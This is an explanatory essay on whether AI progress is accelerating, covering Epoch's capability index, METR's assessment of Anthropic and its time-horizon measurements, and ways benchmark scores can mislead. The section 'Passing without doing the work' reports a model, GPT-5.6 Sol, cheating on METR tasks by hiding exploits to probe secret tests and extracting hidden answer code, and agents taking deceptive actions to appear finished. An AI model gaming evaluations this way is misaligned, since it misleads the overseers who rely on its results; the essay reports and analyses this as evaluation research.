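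- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from question-by-question results on several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of a US high-school competition;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

To each measure, *y*, Epoch fitted eight curves over time, *t*:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
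| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | changes once, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | keeps rising |
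| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | multiplies at a steady rate |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the prediction error on later models, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. For the capabilities index, the first prediction started from June 2024. Epoch decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

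Epoch also guarded against distortion from release schedules. When companies release models more often, a chart with one point per record-setting model has more recent points, so a curve fitted to it gives recent months more weight. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, two of which give every day equal weight. It then tested whether dropping single models or blocks of days would change the ranking of the curves, and the conclusions held up.

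Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. It fits one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch says it can't pin down a growth rate. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than that it is still speeding up.

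Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of the faster trend in time horizons to February or March 2024, at least half a year before the first reasoning model. It also finds several non-reasoning models on the faster trend. A fitted date can easily be wrong by some months, and Epoch puts the break in the same series in October. But Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose at about 11 points a year, much faster than in the year after GPT-4. Epoch notes that several things changed within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering.

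WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line predicted results best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and may not use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so even a real change of slope would be hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on such problems did not speed up.

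It does point to a real limit on the other three measures, which draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where Narayanan and colleagues had expected the largest gains. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on work that a computer can't check, such as a legal strategy or a history essay, and the three measures would look the same either way. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they partly measure the same kinds of work.

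### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months later, METR looked for a second, more recent acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

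The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. All of them show progress speeding up, though at 1.1 the change would be negligible. METR's overall judgment was that the pace is "around twice" the earlier rate, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

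The figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 is partly an artifact, because low starting scores make the trend look steeper than it is.

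Scores from Anthropic's version of the index can't be compared directly with Epoch's, because few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, as C does in the example above. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers can't check that evidence, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redaction and was free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk. According to the notice, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were quite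 uncertain about it. Outsiders should therefore give METR's judgment some weight beyond the published figures, as they would a careful auditor's, but they can't treat the redacted evidence as decisive.

News reports left out some of the qualifications. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim was about capabilities on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic could double its pace on those while improving more slowly on everything else.

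### One speed-up or two?

The best objection to reading all this as continuing acceleration came soon after the assessment, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Its pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models roughly doubled their pace and pulled ahead, so that for a while OpenAI's trend was the industry's trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025, by about the same factor, and then took the lead. If each company has doubled its pace once, the industry is not moving four times as fast as before, and METR may have measured the effect of Anthropic adopting the large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had started a year earlier.

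Public scores on Epoch's index fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. The account would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, because the earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster pace. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above its predecessor. Anthropic was therefore using the method before late 2025, though it may have waited until then to use it at full scale.

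METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about the acceleration of late 2025, and thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to it. It disagrees about the current acceleration, guessing that perhaps 80% of it comes from AI's help with research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own models had put the chance of that at less than 4%. Their 1.7 figure is no firmer than METR's 80%, which is a guess whose basis is largely redacted.

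Sources also disagree about how much of the gain came in a single jump. The ratio of 1.7 for public models depends on one release, Claude Fable 5. If the series stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the ratio is about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the large model called Mythos, with the same slope before and after. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one fits well. dprkay also worries that the index may favour straight lines, because people write harder benchmarks when models improve and developers then train for those benchmarks.

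An acceleration can also be real but temporary. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that laboratories have been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training budget, the company can multiply it by ten and barely notice the cost. It can't repeat this many times, because the method soon takes up most of the budget and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. The argument is reasonable, and dprkay suspects that the share spent on reinforcement learning is already too high to double again. But it implies that the frontier should eventually flatten, and Epoch's index showed no flattening by the summer of 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning model.

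In September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made a broader case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He sees no signs of acceleration and argues that even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He is wrong about acceleration if the comparison begins in 2022 or 2023. But a steady 14 points a year describes the public frontier well enough from late 2024 to the summer of 2026, and METR's evidence to the contrary comes mostly from one company.

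Naam's point about resources is harder to test with an index, because an index measures how much models improve in a year but not the resources used to achieve it. He expects progress to stay extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but he disputes the idea of a runaway explosion. He estimates that such an explosion would require AI's contribution to its own improvement to be five to ten times stronger than it is.

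## How fast is the length of tasks that AI can complete growing?

A gain of 14 points a year on a capability index is hard to picture because the points mean nothing outside the index. METR's time horizon instead measures ability in human working time. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. This unit is clearer, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the test is narrower. METR needs tasks with a known human completion time, and most of its tasks involve software.

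### How METR gets the number

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. Training a classifier takes an expert about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading pictures takes about four hours.

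To find these times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one hour and four hours would average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that this didn't yield a usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR relied on an expert's value instead.

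The AI model then attempts each task six times, using tools, within limits on time and the amount of text it produces. METR's staff look for runs that passed illegitimately and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. On a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the model's log-odds of success are

*α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. At 80% success the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/*β*.

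Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours and *β* is 0.6. Its chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

### What the hours mean

A model's time horizon is measured by how long the tasks take a person, not how long they take the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split it up. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

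An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a day of someone's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring took the whole work into account.

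In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A software engineer and a lawyer could therefore correctly give different estimates of how long a task the same model can complete.

### The record since GPT-4

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
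|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

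The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's post releasing its January suite. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from The Decoder. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so the January figures may be slightly off.

In the 2025 paper, METR found that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more exactly every 196 days (interval 162 to 223). On the January suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days (interval 107 to 161).

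Doubling every 210 days, the figure Greenblatt uses for the historical trend, multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. After two years, a one-hour horizon would be 11 hours at the slower rate and 48 hours at the faster one.

Much of the apparent acceleration, from a doubling time of seven months to about four, came from changing the tasks. On METR's old task suite, the rate since 2019 was 1.9 doublings per year, and the rate since 2023 was 2.2 (a doubling time of 165 days). On the new suite, the rate since 2023 was 2.8. About three-fifths of the increase therefore appeared when METR replaced the suite. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but says that it probably measures a slightly different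 trend.

There was some acceleration on the old tasks too. Their doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, against 196 for the whole period.

Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to be careful about interpreting the 2024 speed-up. They re-estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Most of that increase was in the range where difficulty barely rises, so horizons would have grown quickly even if ability had improved at a steady rate. This can't fully explain the speed-up, because Epoch's index, which doesn't use human times, also sped up that year.

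It also does not explain the growth since o3, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes. From o3 to Mythos Preview, the horizon rose about eightfold in a year, doubling about every four months. The doubling time over that year was nearly six months if Mythos Preview's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, and about two and a half months if it is at the top.

The human times are also uncertain, but this has little effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time were half its true value, correcting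 the error would double every horizon, which would move the line on a logarithmic plot up without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

We can be fairly confident that horizons on this kind of task have been doubling every few months, but much less confident that a particular model's horizon is four hours rather than eight.

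### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fitting the curve requires tasks hard enough to test the model, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Going from always failing one of these five to always passing it raises a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the rest are estimates.

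The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and says the interval is so wide because the tasks are nearly saturated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

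Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to make. Timing people on four attempts at a 16-hour task takes about 64 hours, and four attempts at a 200-hour task would take 800. People also have to finish some of those attempts.

METR's published series of time horizons stopped in May 2026 with Mythos Preview. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. METR says that it has limited capacity, that a test takes at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes only estimates it can stand behind. Such estimates are hard to produce for the strongest models because there are so few long tasks to test them on.

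If METR had tested the stronger, later models on the same suite, it might have had to report "at least 16 hours" for each of them, and readers could easily have mistaken the flat chart for a plateau in capability. Someone who wants a dramatic figure can just as easily overstate progress by quoting 66 hours, the top of Opus 4.6's interval.

Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tries to measure how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only 4. The usual curve also no longer fitted well.

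In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR measured the pace of AI progress mainly with a capability index. Kinniment and colleagues returned to time horizons in their November update, using new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

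The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But these ratings don't measure task length in hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

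Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them work that its own staff needed done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A test like this leaves the best models plenty of room to improve, but knowing only that every model fell short of the standard gives little information about how fast they are approaching it.

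*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the original measure may eventually not be worth maintaining. Possible replacements include observing real work and using AI judges of difficulty that are calibrated to estimate how long tasks take. Many of the replacements would not give results in human hours. METR might then be able to say whether AI makes research ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

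### Half the time, or nearly always

A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models, but few people would give a model work that it fails half the time if the failures were serious or hard to spot. How much shorter must a task be for a model to complete it reliably?

The simplest assumption is that failure is equally likely in every minute of a task. The chance of getting through *t* minutes is then e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the risk per minute. The horizon for a success rate *p*, the task length at which success falls to *p*, is −ln(*p*)/*λ*. The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693), and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

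Measured 80% horizons are shorter still:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | | | 32% |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 minutes | 186 minutes | at most 19% |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizons for all three models come from the original suite, so they differ from those given earlier. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source, gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

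The assumption of constant risk fails because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model also fails some short tasks every time, and a few of these are enough to lower its 80% horizon.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, while assuming a constant chance of failure per minute of task length gives two minutes. Neither estimate is very reliable.

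Users could have had very different impressions of AI progress in 2025 depending on the reliability they needed. Between o3 in April and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon tripled, almost exactly as a doubling time of 131 days would predict, while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 27. Someone who could check the output and try again would have seen the length of usable tasks triple, but someone who needed four successes in five could reasonably have reported almost no growth. If the figure for Mythos Preview is right, the 80% horizon had risen to over three hours by the following spring. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the longer run.

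In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI is far less reliable on real work than any of these figures suggest. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs inside their own companies, and compares it with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which he gets by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units. That horizon is 133 times his central figure for the real horizon at OpenAI (around 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google (around 9 minutes).

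The 26.7-hour figure is a steep extrapolation. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 131 days from Mythos Preview's three hours, it would have been about 7 hours by September. Even 7 hours is more than thirty times the figure for OpenAI, and Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41 when he compares similar models.

A small share of impossible tasks could produce much of this gap, an objection that Naam discusses. The earlier model has a horizon of two hours at 50% success and 24 minutes at 80%. If 15% of the tasks people gave it were impossible or too vague for anyone to do, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it could do that only on tasks of about 5 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall by only a third, to about 80 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

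But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without changing how fast it doubles. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This slow growth is better evidence for his case than the size of the gap, though the data cover only four months. Horizons would also appear to grow slowly if OpenAI's staff gave each new model harder work than the last.

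## Can test scores rise while real ability does not?

If benchmark scores rise quickly while AI improves slowly at real work, the tests may have overstated progress, and the people who saw little of it may have been right. This could happen in several ways. Benchmark questions are often on the public internet, where developers gather training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Developers train for the skills that famous tests measure, and they choose which results to publish. Models sometimes pass a test without doing the work. Most tests cover tasks that a computer can score, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most easily.

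All of these problems occur, but they could explain away the trends since 2022 only if they had also been getting much worse year after year.

### Level errors and slope errors

Suppose ability rises in a straight line, *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years, and a test overstates it by a constant amount *c*. The measured line is then *a* + *c* + *bt*, which is too high but still has slope *b*, so a forecaster would get the pace right. If the overstatement also grows by *d* every year, the measured slope is *b* + *d*, and some of the apparent progress is false. If *b* is zero, all of it is false, because real ability is flat.

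An error can be constant on one scale but not on another. Suppose half of all passes on a test have always been worthless. When the measured score rises from 40% to 80%, the true score rises from 20% to 40%. Both scores double, so the measured ratio is correct even though the level is wrong. But the true gain is only half the measured gain in percentage points, and in log-odds it is 1.0 instead of 1.8.

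Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. If he is right, we can't say exactly how fast AI is improving or how much of a slope is error. But a stall is easier to rule out than a slowdown, because ability that isn't changing gives a flat line on every scale.

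### Leaked questions

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for leaked questions by writing about 1,200 new problems as hard as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. They gave both sets to the leading models, and accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. But the best models of the time lost little or nothing. Leakage had mostly inflated the scores of models behind the frontier, so it can't explain much of the frontier's progress on that test.

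SWE-bench Verified is more exposed to leaks because it takes its tasks from public software projects whose fixes are also public. According to Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that leaks and badly designed tests had limited the benchmark's value for measuring progress at the frontier.

Leaks raise scores, but flawed tests can lower them. OpenAI explains that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, so a model that solves the problem another way may fail. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. If a model can't pass any of those without having seen the answers, its score should be at most 90% to 95%, and a higher score would suggest that it had seen them.

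Leakage probably makes scores on any single benchmark rise faster than ability, because later models have had more chances to see the questions. A model trained in 2026 is more likely to have seen a question from 2023 than a model trained in 2024. Strict tests make progress look slower, since they flatten scores near the top. Because new benchmarks use fresh questions, leakage distorts an index that keeps adding them less than it distorts a long series of scores on one old test.

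### Training for the test

Developers can also train a model on problems like those in the test, which is legitimate and much harder to correct for. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) corrected for it by giving dozens of publicly downloadable models the same extra training on the kind of question in the test. Before this, newer models beat older ones trained with as much computing power. Afterwards, most of that advantage was gone, so the newer models had apparently been better prepared for the test but were not much better otherwise.

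That is a slope error, and the best evidence for one in this debate. The evidence applies to small models on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and to comparisons at equal computing power, so it doesn't imply that larger models were no better.

It is also unclear how much of such a gain we should call false. A model that has practised on a vast number of programming problems really is better at programming, but that doesn't mean it has improved as much at everything else. Epoch's analysis of WeirdML V2, the odd machine-learning test that developers had probably not trained for, found no acceleration, although the data were limited. *METR Time Horizons* argues, as Popst did, that the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary, and predicts that horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. In that case, the fast growth would be real for programming but a poor guide to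 other work and to later years.

### The best of many results

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants this way can choose to publish only the best score.

If all 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of *s*, the best score will be about 2*s* too high on average. The excess is about 1.5*s* with 10 variants and about 2.5*s* with 100. A company that always tests the same number of variants gets the same excess every time, which is a level error. To turn it into a slope error, the company would have to keep multiplying the number of variants, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about one more *s*. This kind of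 selection can easily change the order of two close competitors, but it can't produce years of growth in scores.

Companies can raise their scores further by choosing the test settings. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced scored far higher on FrontierMath than the version it released, so anyone who compared the announced o3 with the released version of its successor would have underestimated the progress between them. Such comparisons can also overestimate progress. An outside tester who runs every public model the same way avoids most of this error.

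### Passing without doing the work

The most alarming figures come from METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did so more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon three ways:

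| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the recent rate. If nobody had looked for cheating, the chart would have shown a large but false acceleration in June 2026.

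METR says it usually checks for cheating by flagging suspicious runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, after which several people review them. Its rule may even be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. But any cheating that goes undetected probably makes the measured trend too steep, because models have most reason to cheat on the hard tasks that only recent models come near to finishing. In its report for March to June 2026, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. It also found cheating among the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

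METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That was sensible, but because the conclusion relied partly on the trend, Sol's horizon can't count as independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Automatic scores against human reviewers

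Code can pass its tests and still need work before a project can accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, scoring the results both by running tests and by having people read the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. None of the attempts that METR reviewed by hand was good enough to accept unchanged. The usual faults were missing tests, formatting problems, and generally poor code quality.

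Testing one model on 18 tasks can show that scores misstate its ability, but not whether they misstate the rate of improvement across models. In March 2026, METR published a larger study of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model as good as the original programmers would score 100%.

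Even after this correction, the maintainers would have turned away roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The automatic scores were also rising faster:

| Analysis | Automatic score minus maintainers' score (standard error) | Difference in points gained per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the 68% correction | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
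| Record-setting models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Tasks from scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Tasks from Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The first column barely changes with the choice of analysis, but the second varies widely. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. METR describes its evidence for a difference in slope as weak.

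METR's comparison of automatic test scores with maintainers' scores is even weaker evidence that tests increasingly overstate ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests with 30 of its 95 solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed with 63 of 95 fifteen months later. A line fitted to all five models rises by about 28 percentage points a year. The maintainers' scores were on average 43% lower than the automatic ones. If they had been exactly 43% lower for every model, they would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly, which is more than the measured difference of 9.6 points. The result can therefore be explained by a constant share of passing solutions that maintainers would reject.

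The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions are also evidence against a growing error in the benchmark. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of solutions that maintainers would accept hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure, so the benchmark missed this progress for part of 2025.

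Rejection is also more final here than in normal work, because the models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The study includes nothing newer than September 2025.

### Work that a computer can't check

Maintainers can review code after a computer has scored it, but many kinds of work never enter a benchmark because no program could score them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and require fewer value judgments.

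In METR's report for the spring of 2026, AI agents finished projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making a program faster. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. But agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

This certainly affects the level, but whether it also affects the slope is the most important open question about these measurements. If judgment started lower but is improving as fast as programming, the trend is a good guide to both, with a delay for judgment. METR found similar growth rates across several domains, which supports this, but most of those domains had answers that a computer could check. A slope error would produce the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon, but four months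 of data from one company can't settle the question.

### Estimated human times

The last possible explanation is error in the human times used to calculate time horizons, since METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times makes the intervals around horizons 14% wider, but ErnestScribbler found that it hardly changes the doubling time, so the error mostly affects how long the horizons are rather than how fast they grow. Overestimating the times for only the long tasks would be worse, because it would inflate the horizons of recent models but not older ones. If the true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 8 hours instead of 16, horizons would have doubled three times in the fourteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of four, and the doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of 3.5. That difference would matter to a forecaster, but horizons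 would still have grown substantially. To remove all the growth over that period, METR would have to have overestimated the human times for the long tasks sixteenfold.

### Tests that are harder to fool

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on paid freelance work. It contains 240 projects that clients had commissioned from professionals in fields such as game development, architecture and animated video. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, so there is no answer key that could leak or automatic grader that an agent could exploit.

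At the start, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a gain of 3.3 in log-odds in thirteen months. With 240 projects, the standard error of that score is only about 3 points. Half of the score depends on one new model, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But 21% is still eight times the first result.

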